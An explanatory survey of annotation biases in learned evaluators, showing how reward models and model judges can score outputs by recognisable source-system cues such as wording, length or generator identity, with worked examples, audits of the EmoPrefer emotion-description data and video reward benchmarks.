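# Annotation biases in learned evaluators: how surface features reveal the source system and inflate apparent quality

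## What a learned evaluator is and how it can score the source instead of the output

A learned evaluator is a model that scores the outputs of other systems, which may be chat answers, translations, video clips, computer programs or plans. Some learn from labelled examples, and others are general language models prompted to act as graders. Learned evaluators are most useful where no simple rule can check the result, such as when judging which of two summaries would serve a reader better. They can give graded scores and assess reasoning partway through, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes, but their standards still come from the data and criteria that people supplied.

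A reward model produces scores that developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. A translation metric rates translated sentences, and a verifier estimates whether a program or a proof is correct. A language-model judge is a general chat model with a grading instruction in its prompt. The source system is the model, program or person that produced the output being judged, also called the generator when the output is generated text, images or video.

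Source systems leave traces in their outputs. If some systems also win more often than others, an evaluator can reach high accuracy by recognising the system instead of judging the output. This is one form of annotation bias, a pattern in labelled data that results from how people collected or labelled the outputs and that predicts the label without measuring the intended quality.

### Labels, scores and choices

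The label for training a reward model is usually a human comparison of two answers. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) traces later alternatives, including feedback from an AI model and labels that a program computes from the outcome of a task. A stronger model can also label data for weaker ones. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), gpt-oss-120b supplied the preference labels used to train much smaller Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, as judges. Any bias in the larger model's verdicts then enters the labels as if it reflected quality.

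Evaluators come in two common formats. Some take one output and return a number, such as the probability that a program is correct. Others choose between two outputs. Their data consists of preference pairs, each holding two outputs for the same prompt with a label that marks one as better. Reward models usually straddle the two formats, since they learn from pairs but return a score for a single output. What connects the pairs to the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that also serves to rate sports teams from their match results:

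$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

The left side is the probability that output $y_1$ beats output $y_2$ for the prompt $x$, and $r$ is the score. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each output a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring output about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it about 88%. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes the standard way to fit $r$, which is to adjust it until the choices in the labelled data are as probable as possible. The formula does not restrict which features can produce a lead. A correct step in the argument, a longer answer or a sign of who wrote it can each do so if it correlates with winning in the data.

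### Three conditions for the bias

Using the source can help an evaluator when the source can be identified from the output, the sources differ in average quality or popularity, and the data includes comparisons between outputs from different sources.

There is strong evidence that text reveals its source. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written an answer. It was right on 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer barely lowered its accuracy, so word choice carries much of the signal. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased or translated the answers, which suggests that the models differ in content too. Related models are harder to tell apart. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, compared with 25%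 for guessing.

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) used a simpler classifier with far fewer training texts, and tried harder to remove traces of the source model. The classifier correctly identified which of eight models from different families had written a raw answer 81% of the time. After the answers were fully paraphrased and then stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation, its accuracy was still 56%, compared with 12.5% by chance. A source cue is any feature of an output that helps identify the model that wrote it. Many source cues belong to the surface form, which is whatever can change without changing the output's correctness or meaning, such as layout, identifier names or word choice. The 56% accuracy after rewriting suggests that some source cues are not part of the surface form, or at least that ordinary rewriting doesn't remove them.

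A judge can also recognise some sources without training on labelled examples of each system. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave current models a single text and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right laboratory for 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only about 20% of the texts from eight other laboratories. The three strongest models in the test attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. If a judge's scores depend on the apparent source, a new system could score higher or lower because its style resembles another system's. The study measured attribution, not scoring, so it shows that some judges could score the source but not whether they do.

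Recognising the source system helps an evaluator only if some systems do better than others in the labelled data. A system's source prior is the overall rate at which its outputs are preferred or correct in that data. These priors usually differ widely, because people who build datasets tend to collect outputs from whatever systems are available, old and new, large and small. *IsoVRBench* (2026), for example, describes video preference benchmarks whose fixed sets of generators are of very unequal quality. Priors can differ even where correctness is not at issue, because a system wins more often if annotators like its style.

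Whether the third condition holds depends on how the dataset is built. JudgeBench tests whether language-model judges can pick the objectively correct answer from a pair. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), in 350 of its pairs both answers come from GPT-4o, and in another 270 both come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so recognising the model doesn't help a judge choose between them. When outputs are scored individually, the condition holds whenever a dataset pools outputs from several systems and reports one figure for the whole pool.

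### A worked example

Suppose two systems, A and B, write plans as JSON, a text format for structured data. Each plan is a set of steps, or nodes, with links that show which step must precede which. A names its nodes "step_1", "step_2" and so on, while B names them "n-a", "n-b". Consistently renaming the nodes in a plan would not affect whether it works. A's plans are correct 80% of the time and B's 40%. The dataset holds 100 plans from each.

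An evaluator that uses only the naming scheme could score every plan with A's names at 0.8 and every plan with B's names at 0.4, and call a plan correct when its score exceeds 0.5. It would accept all of A's plans and be right about 80 of them, and reject all of B's and be right about 60. Its accuracy would be 140 out of 200, or 70%. Calling every plan correct would give only 60%, so the evaluator would appear to have learned something about plans. Its scores would also be well calibrated, since 80% of the plans it scores at 0.8 are correct.

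Accuracy depends on the chosen threshold, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct plan scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ordering gives an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

The dataset contains 120 correct plans and 80 incorrect ones, which makes 9,600 possible draws of one correct and one incorrect plan. In 4,800 of them, the correct plan comes from A and the incorrect one from B, and the evaluator ranks them correctly. In 800, the sources are reversed and it ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 4,000, both plans come from the same system, so their scores tie. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71. When the plans all come from A or all from B, every draw is a tie and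 the AUC is 0.5.

A third system, C, copies A's naming scheme, and 30% of its plans are correct. The evaluator scores every C plan at 0.8, which overstates C's accuracy by 50 percentage points, and ranks C above B, the better system.

| Plans | Actually correct | Mean score | Accuracy of verdicts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.8 | 80% | 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 0.4 | 60% | 0.5 |
| A and B pooled | 60% | 0.6 | 70% | 0.71 |
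| C | 30% | 0.8 | 30% | 0.5 |

Accuracy within a single source can also mislead. The figures of 80% for A and 60% for B only restate how often each system is right or wrong. The within-source AUC reveals that the evaluator is scoring the source, because it measures whether a good plan by A scores higher than a bad plan by A. A held-out-source split, in which the test outputs come from systems absent from the training data, as C was, would also have given a warning.

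The problem is worse when the evaluator compares pairs of outputs. Suppose A and B attempt the same 100 tasks, their successes are independent, and we keep only the tasks where exactly one of them is correct. A alone succeeds on 48 and B alone on 8, so an evaluator that always chooses A is right in 48 of 56 cases, or 86%, up from 70% for single scores. A Bradley–Terry model given only the names would assign A's scheme a lead of about 1.8, which corresponds to a probability of 48/56. The other 8 cases are counter-prior pairs, in which the preferred output comes from the system that usually loses. The evaluator gets all of them wrong, yet its overall accuracy is still 86%.

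In *A Re-examination of Machine Learning Approaches for Sentence-Level MT Evaluation*, Albrecht and Hwa (2007) fitted a translation metric to human ratings from 2003 and applied it to ten translation systems from 2004, whose average human ratings ran from 0.255 to 0.655 on a scale up to 1. The metric's rank correlation with human judgments was 0.602 over all ten systems together (1 would mean an identical ordering, 0 no relation), but ranged from 0.237 to 0.581 within single systems. Albrecht and Hwa explained that the correlation is higher across systems because most metrics can tell that one system's sentences are better than another's when the systems span a wide range of quality.

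That drop does not prove that the metric recognised the source systems. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a human translation and is not trained, so it cannot learn a system's characteristic features. Yet its correlation fell in the same way, from 0.588 overall to between 0.265 and 0.527 within systems. Outputs of one system also vary less in quality, which lowers the correlation even for a metric that measures only quality. The within-system figures do show how much of the overall correlation would remain if the task were to pick the better of two sentences from the same system. Much of it would remain for this metric, but none would for the invented evaluator.

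### Recognising a source, relying on it, and liking a feature

A model may be able to identify a source without using that information when it assigns a score. To show that the score relies on the source, a researcher has to change the source cue while keeping the substance fixed and see whether the score changes, or look at counter-prior pairs and see which way the evaluator errs. The high accuracy in naming authors that Sun and colleagues report establishes only the first condition for the bias, which is that a model can identify the source.

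The measured effect of source style on reward can be small. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models give higher rewards to text in the style of particular language models. It correlated reward with how far a text's likelihood under one model departed from a baseline across several models. This measure of style accounted for about 1% of the variance in reward ranks on average, and for 4 to 16% with individual models. Even these figures may partly reflect quality, since a strong model's typical text may earn a higher reward by being better.

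A suspected cue may also turn out not to matter. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models follow individual users' wishes, had another model paraphrase every response, and the reward models' preferences held. This is good evidence against reliance on particular phrases but weaker evidence against reliance on the source, because a full paraphrase alone only lowered recognition of the source from 81% to 72% in experiments by Modarres and colleagues.

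Many known biases of evaluators do not involve the source. Ye and colleagues discuss reward models that favour long answers, or answers that agree with the user whether or not the user is right. *DynaCF* (2026) adds formatting, markers of confidence and template-like expressions to the list. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, isolates such preferences. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each answer in RM-Bench exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The test compares every style of the better answer with every style of the worse one, which makes nine pairings. In the hard cases, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that fails on these favours length or layout, and the style cannot be a clue to the author, because every answer appears in all three styles.

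The categories overlap in practice, since length becomes a source cue as soon as one system writes longer answers than another. Comparing outputs from the same system helps to separate the categories, because an evaluator that relies only on the source has no basis for choosing between them, while one that favors length will still pick the longer output. Making outputs equally long may remove the effect of a preference for length but leave the source identifiable. When Sun and colleagues instructed four models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy in telling the models apart fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

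Self-preference is a language-model judge's tendency to favour its own output. It is harmful when the judge's answer is the worse of the two, but a judge that prefers its own answer may have written the better one.

### From human-or-machine classifiers to hypothesis-only baselines

One early learned evaluator scored the source on purpose. Corston-Oliver, Gamon and Brockett (2001), in *A machine learning approach to the automatic evaluation of machine translation*, reasoned that the better a translation system is, the more its output resembles human writing. At Microsoft Research, they took 100,000 Spanish sentences from software manuals and help files, each with a published human translation into English, and translated them again with the company's own system. They then trained decision trees to tell the human translations from the machine ones using 46 features, such as how predictable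 the word sequence was, how phrases branched and how densely pronouns occurred. On unseen sentences, the trees were right 82.89% of the time, against a baseline of 50%.

The estimated probability that a person wrote a sentence could then serve as its score, and the classifier's accuracy should fall as the translation system improved. This method needed no human ratings, because the origin of each sentence was the label, and it showed developers which constructions distinguished their system's output from human writing. Corston-Oliver and colleagues claimed only to measure fluency and said that a full evaluation would also have to check whether the translation preserved the meaning. Human authorship was a fair proxy for quality under that restriction and with the machine translation of 2001.

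Albrecht and Hwa trained many classifiers to recognize a sentence's source and found that their accuracy was only loosely related to how well their scores matched human ratings. Among classifiers that were right about 80% of the time, the correlation with human ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.35. A classifier with a larger set of features approached 90% accuracy, but its correlation of 0.362 was still well below that of METEOR, a standard metric of the time. They recommended training on the human ratings directly.

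Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, proposed judging language models by whether they can tell real text from contrived text, and noted that the result depends on how the contrived text is made. Any model passes if the contrived text is crude, and none can if that text is nearly a copy of the real text.

In 2018, two groups showed that such a shortcut can easily arise unintentionally. Both studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from a first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers had read a premise and written one hypothesis of each type. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct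 answer depends on the premise, the classifier was right on 67.0% of SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common answer. On the two MultiNLI test sets, it was right on 53.9% and 52.3%.

The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a contradiction quickly, they added a word like "not" or "nobody". To write something that must be true, they used a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". Models that saw both sentences also benefited from these habits. One of the best at the time got 86.5% of SNLI right overall, but only 72.7% of the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting the easy examples would not have solved the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word becomes a sign that the label is not contradiction.

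Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. On six of them, the classifier did better than always guessing the most common answer, but on the other four it did not. Its advantage was largest on datasets where people had been asked to write the hypotheses. The paper also cites an earlier result on the Story Cloze task, which asks for the right ending to a four-sentence story. A team had achieved the best result at the time by using the writing style of the two possible endings and ignoring the story.

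In these datasets, the telltale style came from a person following a particular instruction rather than from competing systems, but the same method is easy to apply to systems. A content-blind probe is a simple predictor given only facts such as length or source system, so its accuracy shows how well the labels can be predicted without judging any output. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied such probes to preferences between descriptions of emotion in video and found that they did about as well as trained judges. This match doesn't show how the judges reached their answers, but it means their accuracy isn't evidence that they judged the content.

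## Emotion descriptions: predicting the preferred text without reading it

The emotion descriptions that Yang and colleagues tested come from EmoPrefer, a collection of human judgments about short video clips. Each item contains a clip of a person speaking, two written descriptions of that person's emotional state, and a human verdict on which fits better. A description might cite a tense voice and a serious expression as signs of worry. Many different descriptions of one clip can be accurate, so comparing each with a single reference text works badly. Earlier work therefore asked people which of two descriptions was better, but this takes a lot of labour. In *EmoPrefer*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could replace the annotators by predicting their choices. They also planned to use the data to train reward models.

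The first release, V1, draws on 1,368 clips that two existing datasets had both described, which gave one description from each dataset. Three annotators, all students of emotion recognition, chose the first description, the second or a tie, and only the 574 unanimous items went into V1. The second release, V2, has 2,096 pairs with descriptions from seven generators, and a single annotator labelled each pair. *MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 emotion recognition competition that supplies both releases as training data for one of its tracks.

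Yang and colleagues audited V2 in July 2026. They dropped 471 ties, which left 1,625 decided pairs. The two descriptions in each pair come from different generators, so a judge that recognises the generators can always use their identity as a cue.

The competition scores judges by weighted F1 (WAF). For each position, first or second, precision $P$ is the share of the judge's choices of that position that match the human label, and recall $R$ is the share of pairs with that label that the judge gets right. F1 combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, and WAF averages the two F1 values in proportion to how common each label is:

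$$\text{WAF} = 100\left(\frac{n_1}{N}F1_1 + \frac{n_2}{N}F1_2\right)$$

$n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of pairs with each label, and $N$ is their sum. V2 has 1,000 pairs with one label and 625 with the other. Always choosing the more common position would be right 61.5% of the time but score a WAF of 46.9, because the F1 for the other position is zero. Guessing at random with equal odds would score about 51.

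### Probes that see only lengths and names

Yang and colleagues fitted content-blind probes to these pairs using logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. A probe given only the character counts of the two descriptions scored 56.1, one given only the names of the two generators scored 65.5, and one given both scored 65.8.

They compared the probes with judges they had fine-tuned on the same pairs. A text-only judge built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.5. Judges built on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also accepts video and sound, scored 66.8 with 12 frames and sound, 67.2 with 16 frames and sound, and 67.0 with 8 frames and no sound. All four scores fall within the combined probe's 95% confidence interval (63.2 to 68.2). Another judge, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, scored lower, at 59.7.

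The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it had the generators' names, while the judges had to infer the source from the writing. But Yang and colleagues kept whichever version of each direct-answer judge scored best on the test pairs, which inflates those judges' scores.

Length explains little of the result. On the 310 pairs whose descriptions differ in length by less than 15%, the length probe fell to 40.0, while the generator probe scored 63.6, the text-only judge 65.6 and the 12-frame judge 65.3. Access to the clip made no detectable difference on these pairs. The text-only judge was right on 38 where the 12-frame judge was wrong, and wrong on 37 where the 12-frame judge was right. A sample of 310 could hide a small benefit from video, and the two judges use different underlying models, but a large benefit should have been visible.

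### How the names predict the labels

The judges do not receive the generators' names, but the wording of a description almost always reveals its generator. A classifier that counts words and two-word phrases identified the right generator for 99.5% of descriptions, compared with 14.3% by chance. The generators' win rates range from 32% to 79%. Length alone does not explain these differences, since the generator with the longest descriptions wins only 63% of its pairs. A rule that always picks the generator with the higher win rate in the training data matches 1,073 of the 1,625 labels, or 66%.

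Yang and colleagues ran two experiments to check that their probes depend on the names. In the first, they shuffled the names across pairs and refitted the generator probe. Its score dropped from 65.5 to 47.3, about what it would get by always choosing the more common position. In the second, they swapped the two names within each test pair without refitting the combined probe. This reversed 45% of its decisions, compared with 32% when they swapped the lengths. Neither experiment shows how the fine-tuned judges decide.

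V1 is even easier to predict. Length alone and generator alone each score 79.7 on its 563 decided pairs. V1 has only two generators, and their descriptions differ substantially in length in all but one pair, so matching lengths can't separate the effect of length from that of the source. In the original tests on V1, the best model scored 67.2, and Lian and colleagues concluded that current models still struggle to predict these preferences. Unlike that model, the probes were trained on the labels, but they needed neither the clip nor the text of the descriptions.

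### The pairs that contradict the source prior

The remaining 552 labels contradict the win-rate rule, so a judge that relies on the source will get these counter-prior pairs wrong. Yang and colleagues computed the win rates for each fifth of the data from the other four fifths, to keep test labels out of the definition of a counter-prior pair.

| Judge | WAF, all pairs | WAF, counter-prior pairs | Sided with the prior on counter-prior pairs |
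|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, text only | 66.5 | 20.4 | 79.7% |
| Fine-tuned, 8 frames, no sound | 67.0 | 27.4 | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 12 frames and sound | 66.8 | 27.5 | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuned, 16 frames and sound | 67.2 | 31.2 | 69.0% |
| Fine-tuned, reasons first, 8 frames | 59.7 | 41.5 | 59.4% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.3 | 36.5 | 64% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL | 64.9 | 32.8 | 67% |
| Untrained LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 55.7 | 44.7 | 56% |

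Yang and colleagues report a range of 63 to 80% for trained judges, but the individual figures they list are 69.0% to 79.7% for judges that answer directly and 59.4% for the one that reasons first. Random guessing would give 50%, so the judges' errors consistently favour the usual winner. The reasoning judge's errors favour it less, but that judge is also less accurate overall, so reasoning did not help it find the better description.

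How much this proves depends on the quality of the labels. A label can contradict the prior because the weaker generator did better on that clip, or because the annotator made a mistake. In the second case, a perfect judge would agree with the prior. The V1 annotators agreed with each other on 69.3% of pairs excluding ties and 59.2% including them. For the competition's test set, three annotators judged each of 1,000 new pairs and reached consensus on only 380. A single annotator's choice is therefore weak evidence of which description is better.

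A rough calculation gives the share of counter-prior labels that are annotator mistakes. If annotators make mistakes independently, agreement of 69.3% implies that each is right about 81% of the time. For 66% of the labels to match the prior, the favoured generator's description must then be better in about 76% of pairs. Annotators would mislabel 19% of those, or about 14% of all pairs. Since counter-prior pairs make up 34% of the data, about 42% of them would be mislabelled. A perfect judge would side with the prior on that 42%, and a judge that ignored the source and made random errors would side with it on between 42% and 50% of counter-prior pairs. The direct-answer judges side with it on 69 to 80%, well above that range.

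However, the conclusion is sensitive to the assumed accuracy of the annotators. If V2's annotators were right only 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 79% for a perfect judge, about the same as the text-only judge. Nobody has measured annotator agreement on V2, because each pair has only one label. But the text-only judge's behaviour is unlikely to come from perfect judgment, since it never had the clip and could at best tell which description sounded more plausible. For the judges that did have the clip, the counter-prior result is strong evidence that they favour certain generators, but it doesn't show how much of that preference is a response to better descriptions. Labels from several annotators per pair would reduce this uncertainty.

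### The same lean without training

Three of the judges in the table had no training on EmoPrefer's labels, so they cannot have learned the win rates from them. They still agreed with the prior on 56 to 67% of counter-prior pairs. Yang and colleagues infer that untrained Qwen2.5-Omni shares a stylistic preference with the annotators. If so, the annotators may have rewarded a way of writing, such as a confident or detailed description, that the models also tend to choose.

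Another possibility is that some generators describe the clips more accurately and that both people and models notice. The audit cannot rule this out, and Yang and colleagues state that their results do not mean human preferences are inherently stylistic. Having annotators compare two descriptions from the same generator would help decide between these explanations, but neither release contains such pairs.

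Yang and colleagues also suggest that stronger models follow the prior more, citing rates of 56%, 67% and 73%. The 73% matches the fine-tuned 12-frame Omni judge. The untrained Omni followed the prior 64% of the time, less than Qwen2.5-VL, so the rate does not rise steadily across the three untrained models.

On the competition's test set of 379 pairs, untrained Qwen2.5-Omni came first with 78.7, while several older models scored about 37. Lian and colleagues, who organised the competition, had instead taken Omni's lead as a sign that human preferences depend strongly on what can be seen and heard in the clips. But Qwen2.5-VL, which has no audio input, scored 76.8. Two of the older models, Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID, had an accuracy of 53.03% and a WAF of 36.76, exactly what a model would get by choosing the same position every time. Their low scores reflect a failure to compare the descriptions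 at all, so the gap between them and Omni is weak evidence for the value of watching the clip.

### A reward model with three heads

To look for a signal beyond length and source, Yang and colleagues built a reward model whose score has three parts. They adapted it from ODIN, an earlier method that separates a reward model's taste for length from its estimate of quality. A shared language model feeds three small output layers, or heads, and their scores for a description $d$ add up:

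$$r(d) = r_C(d) + r_L(d) + r_G(d)$$

The length head $r_L$ and the generator head $r_G$ are there to absorb the two shortcuts, leaving everything else to the content head $r_C$. Training minimises the sum of three terms. The first is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for a preferred description $d^+$ and a rejected one $d^-$, where $\sigma$ turns the lead into a probability:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(r(d^+) - r(d^-))$$

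The second term uses each head's correlation, within a training batch, with the description's length or its generator's win rate:

$$L_{\text{corr}} = |\text{corr}(r_C, \text{length})| + |\text{corr}(r_C, \text{win rate})| - \text{corr}(r_L, \text{length}) - \text{corr}(r_G, \text{win rate})$$

It penalises the content head for any correlation with either, and rewards the length head for tracking length and the generator head for tracking the win rate. The third term keeps the content head's weights $w_C$ from pointing in the same direction as those of the other heads:

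$$L_{\text{dir}} = |w_C \cdot w_L| + |w_C \cdot w_G|$$

Yang and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight. After training, they discarded the length and generator heads and scored each description with $r_C$ alone.

In the text-only version, the correlation penalty worked as intended. The content head's correlations with length and win rate fell below 0.1, and it agreed with the prior on 48% of counter-prior pairs. But its WAF over all pairs was 50.5, about chance level, compared with 61.3 for the text-only model without the penalty. Removing length and source left very little of what the model had learned.

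The audio-visual version overcorrected and began to lean against the usual winner. Its content head scored 58.4 on counter-prior pairs, siding with the prior on only 42% of them, but scored just 46.2 over all pairs. This version is also a poor test of whether video helps. A simpler audio-visual reward model trained without the penalty scored only 50.6 on the length-matched pairs, so there was little ability for the penalty to remove.

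Yang and colleagues caution that the penalty may also remove real signs of quality. If some generators win more often because they describe emotions more accurately, a good measure of accuracy will correlate with the win rate, and the loss will penalize the content head for using that measure. If the content head then performs near chance, the model may have learned only the shortcuts, or the penalty may have removed some of what it learned about quality. The same problem arises whenever developers use such penalties to correct an evaluator.

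### Judging small edits to one description

Another way to test whether an evaluator attends to content is to change only a few words of the text. In *Learning to Prefer Reliably*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to plan small edits to preferred descriptions. Each edit changed the emotion, changed its intensity, contradicted evidence in the clip, or deleted a piece of evidence. The two versions share almost all their wording, so the original generator's style cannot give either one an advantage.

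Before any training on EmoPrefer, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Omni could clearly respond to some differences in content. It scored 87.1 on changed emotions, 63.5 on contradicted evidence and 52.3 on wrong intensity. Fine-tuning on ordinary V2 pairs raised its score on V1 from 73.4 to 75.7 but lowered its average over the four types of edit from 70.2 to 68.3. So a judge can agree more with EmoPrefer's labels while getting worse at spotting errors, although the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni improved on both measures after the same training.

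Even these tests do not require a judge to watch the clip. One edit replaced "criticism or concern" with "empathy or reassurance" but left the descriptions of a tense, anxious voice and a serious expression, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch from the text alone. Deleting evidence makes the wrong version shorter, which helps any judge that favours longer text.

Training on such edits as well as ordinary pairs produced stronger judges. A combination of three judges, two of them trained on the edits, reached 80.3 on V1, where untrained GPT-5.5 scored 66.3. A follow-up, *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reached 79.75 with a single 7-billion-parameter judge. Both scores are close to the 79.7 that Yang and colleagues obtained from length alone. The comparison is not exact, because the length probe was trained on other V1 pairs and the judges on V2, but a score of 80 on V1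 is no evidence that a judge has checked the descriptions against the clip.

The follow-up also asked judges to quote the wrong words and correct them. A judge fine-tuned only on ordinary pairs scored 86.4 at choosing between the original and a version with a changed emotion. When it had to quote the error, its answers overlapped with the altered words by only 31% on average (F1 over words and word fragments). Huang and colleagues trained a judge to find and repair errors, and it reached 92%. The ordinary judge had not been trained on this task, but about 90% of its answers followed the required format, so formatting mistakes explain little of the gap.

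## Video reward models: generator identity as a predictor of human preference

EmoPrefer's generators described existing clips in words, and their names alone predicted fairly well which description people preferred. In October 2026, *IsoVRBench* reported a similar result for generators that produce the clips themselves. The identities of two video generators predict human choices between their clips better than most video reward models do. The study also built pairs in which both clips come from the same generator, so that identity cannot predict the choice, and used them to test and train reward models.

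VideoReward is a typical video reward model, which scores how good a clip is for a given prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues built it in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) by giving 16,000 prompts to 12 generators and combining the resulting clips into 182,000 pairs. Annotators compared the clips in each pair on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt, and VideoReward learned to score all three. The two clips always came from different generators, as the paired descriptions in EmoPrefer did.

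A classifier can recognise which generator made a video. *SAGA* (Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) trained one to tell 19 video generators apart from each other and from real footage. It was right on 95% of clips overall, and its accuracy per generator averaged 88%. Most of those generators are now old, and the study did not test reward models. File properties such as frame count and frame rate can also reveal the source. The dataset card for *VideoGen-RewardBench*, a test set by Liu and colleagues, shows a pair in which the Kling 1.5 clip has 153 frames at 30 per second and the MiniMax clip has 141 frames at 25 per second.

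### Predicting preferences from two names

*IsoVRBench* tested a predictor that uses only the generators' names on three benchmarks of human preference. VideoGen-RewardBench contains expert judgments of clips from 12 generators. GenAI-Bench contains votes from visitors to the public platform described in *GenAI Arena* (2024), mostly on short clips from older generators. *VBench-2.0* (2025) compares four generators on 18 specific properties, such as human anatomy and camera motion.

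The predictor divides a benchmark's pairs into five parts. For each pair, it picks the generator that won more often when the same two generators were compared in the other four parts. It receives neither the clips nor the prompt. These head-to-head records are informative because the generators differ so much in quality. On VideoGen-RewardBench, EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8% of its comparisons and Kling 1.5 wins 80.9%.

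| Benchmark | Generators | Pairs, without ties | Names only | VideoReward | Best of nine reward models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 20,997 | 77.4% | 73.2% | 77.5% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 1,270 | 74.1% | 69.9% | 80.8% |
| VBench-2.0 (four properties) | 4 | 2,494 | 78.2% | 50.6% | 66.2% |

On all three benchmarks, VideoReward predicted human preferences less accurately than the generators' names alone did. Liu and colleagues had measured slightly higher accuracies for VideoReward, 73.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench and 72.9% on GenAI-Bench, but these are also below the names-only figures.

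Some other reward models matched or beat the predictor. UnifiedReward-2.0-8B matched it on VideoGen-RewardBench. On GenAI-Bench, PickScore equalled its 74.1%, and two UnifiedReward models reached 80.5% and 80.8%. Their lead of more than six points suggests that they respond to something besides how often each generator usually wins. The predictor may also fall slightly short of the best accuracy possible from generator names alone on GenAI-Bench, since 1,270 pairs spread over 45 possible pairings leave only about 28 for each. On VBench-2.0, no reward model came within ten points of the predictor.

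As with EmoPrefer, these results do not prove that any reward model recognises generators, but an accuracy of around 75% on these benchmarks is not evidence that a model compares the clips carefully. Accuracy on counter-prior pairs alone would be more informative. *IsoVRBench* does not report it, although doing so would need no new labels, because VideoGen-RewardBench stores the generator's name with every clip.

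A generator's source prior also depends on what annotators judge. In *VBench-2.0*, people preferred CogVideoX-1.5 in 5% of comparisons on human anatomy but in 65% of those on complex plots, counting a tie as half a win. A reward model that applied one overall ranking of generators to every property would therefore make many mistakes.

### VideoReward's errors on four generators

*IsoVRBench* argues that VideoReward's scores reflect which generator made a video. For each of the four generators in VBench-2.0, the paper compares the generator's win rate in human judgments with the win rate implied by VideoReward's scores.

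| Generator | Wins, people | Wins, VideoReward | Difference | In VideoReward's training data, per *IsoVRBench* | In the training data, per Liu and colleagues | Clip length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling | 64.6% | 70.9% | +6.3 | yes | earlier versions | 10.0 s |
| CogVideo | 28.1% | 40.9% | +12.8 | yes | no | 10.1 s |
| Sora | 61.9% | 47.9% | −14.0 | no | no | 5.0 s |
| HunyuanVideo | 47.6% | 41.1% | −6.5 | no | no | 5.3 s |

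*IsoVRBench* reports that VideoReward overrates the two generators it was trained on and underrates the two it was not. This would fit a model that had learned how well familiar generators usually perform but had no such information about new ones. The paper adds that with four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. Of the 16 ways to mark each generator as overrated or underrated, two separate the trained pair from the untrained pair.

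The two papers disagree about the training data, which weakens the case. *IsoVRBench* treats VideoGen-RewardBench as the data VideoReward learned from. Liu and colleagues, who built both the benchmark and VideoReward, describe the benchmark as a separate test set made from another group's clips. Their list of 12 training generators includes Kling 1.0 and 1.5 but no version of CogVideo. If that list is right, VideoReward could not have learned from its training data how people rated CogVideo, yet it overrates CogVideo more than any other generator.

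Clip length would explain the pattern equally well. *VBench-2.0* lists ten-second clips for the two overrated generators, Kling and CogVideo, and clips of about five seconds for the two underrated ones, Sora and HunyuanVideo. VideoReward samples two frames per second, so it would receive about 20 frames from each of the longer clips and about 10 from each of the shorter ones. Its training clips lasted three to six seconds. If so, length could be acting as a source cue, or VideoReward might favour longer clips whichever generator made them. Rescoring all the clips after cutting them to five seconds would help separate these explanations from a learned ranking.

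Results for VideoScore, another reward model, also suggest that accuracy depends on the generators. VideoScore was trained mostly on clips from older systems. Liu and colleagues found that it was right on 71.7% of GenAI-Bench, which mostly uses older generators, but on only 50.2% of VideoGen-RewardBench. *IsoVRBench* measured a smaller drop for VideoScore's first version, from 70.4% to 61.1%. Some of the drop may reflect harder comparisons, because newer generators make fewer obvious errors.

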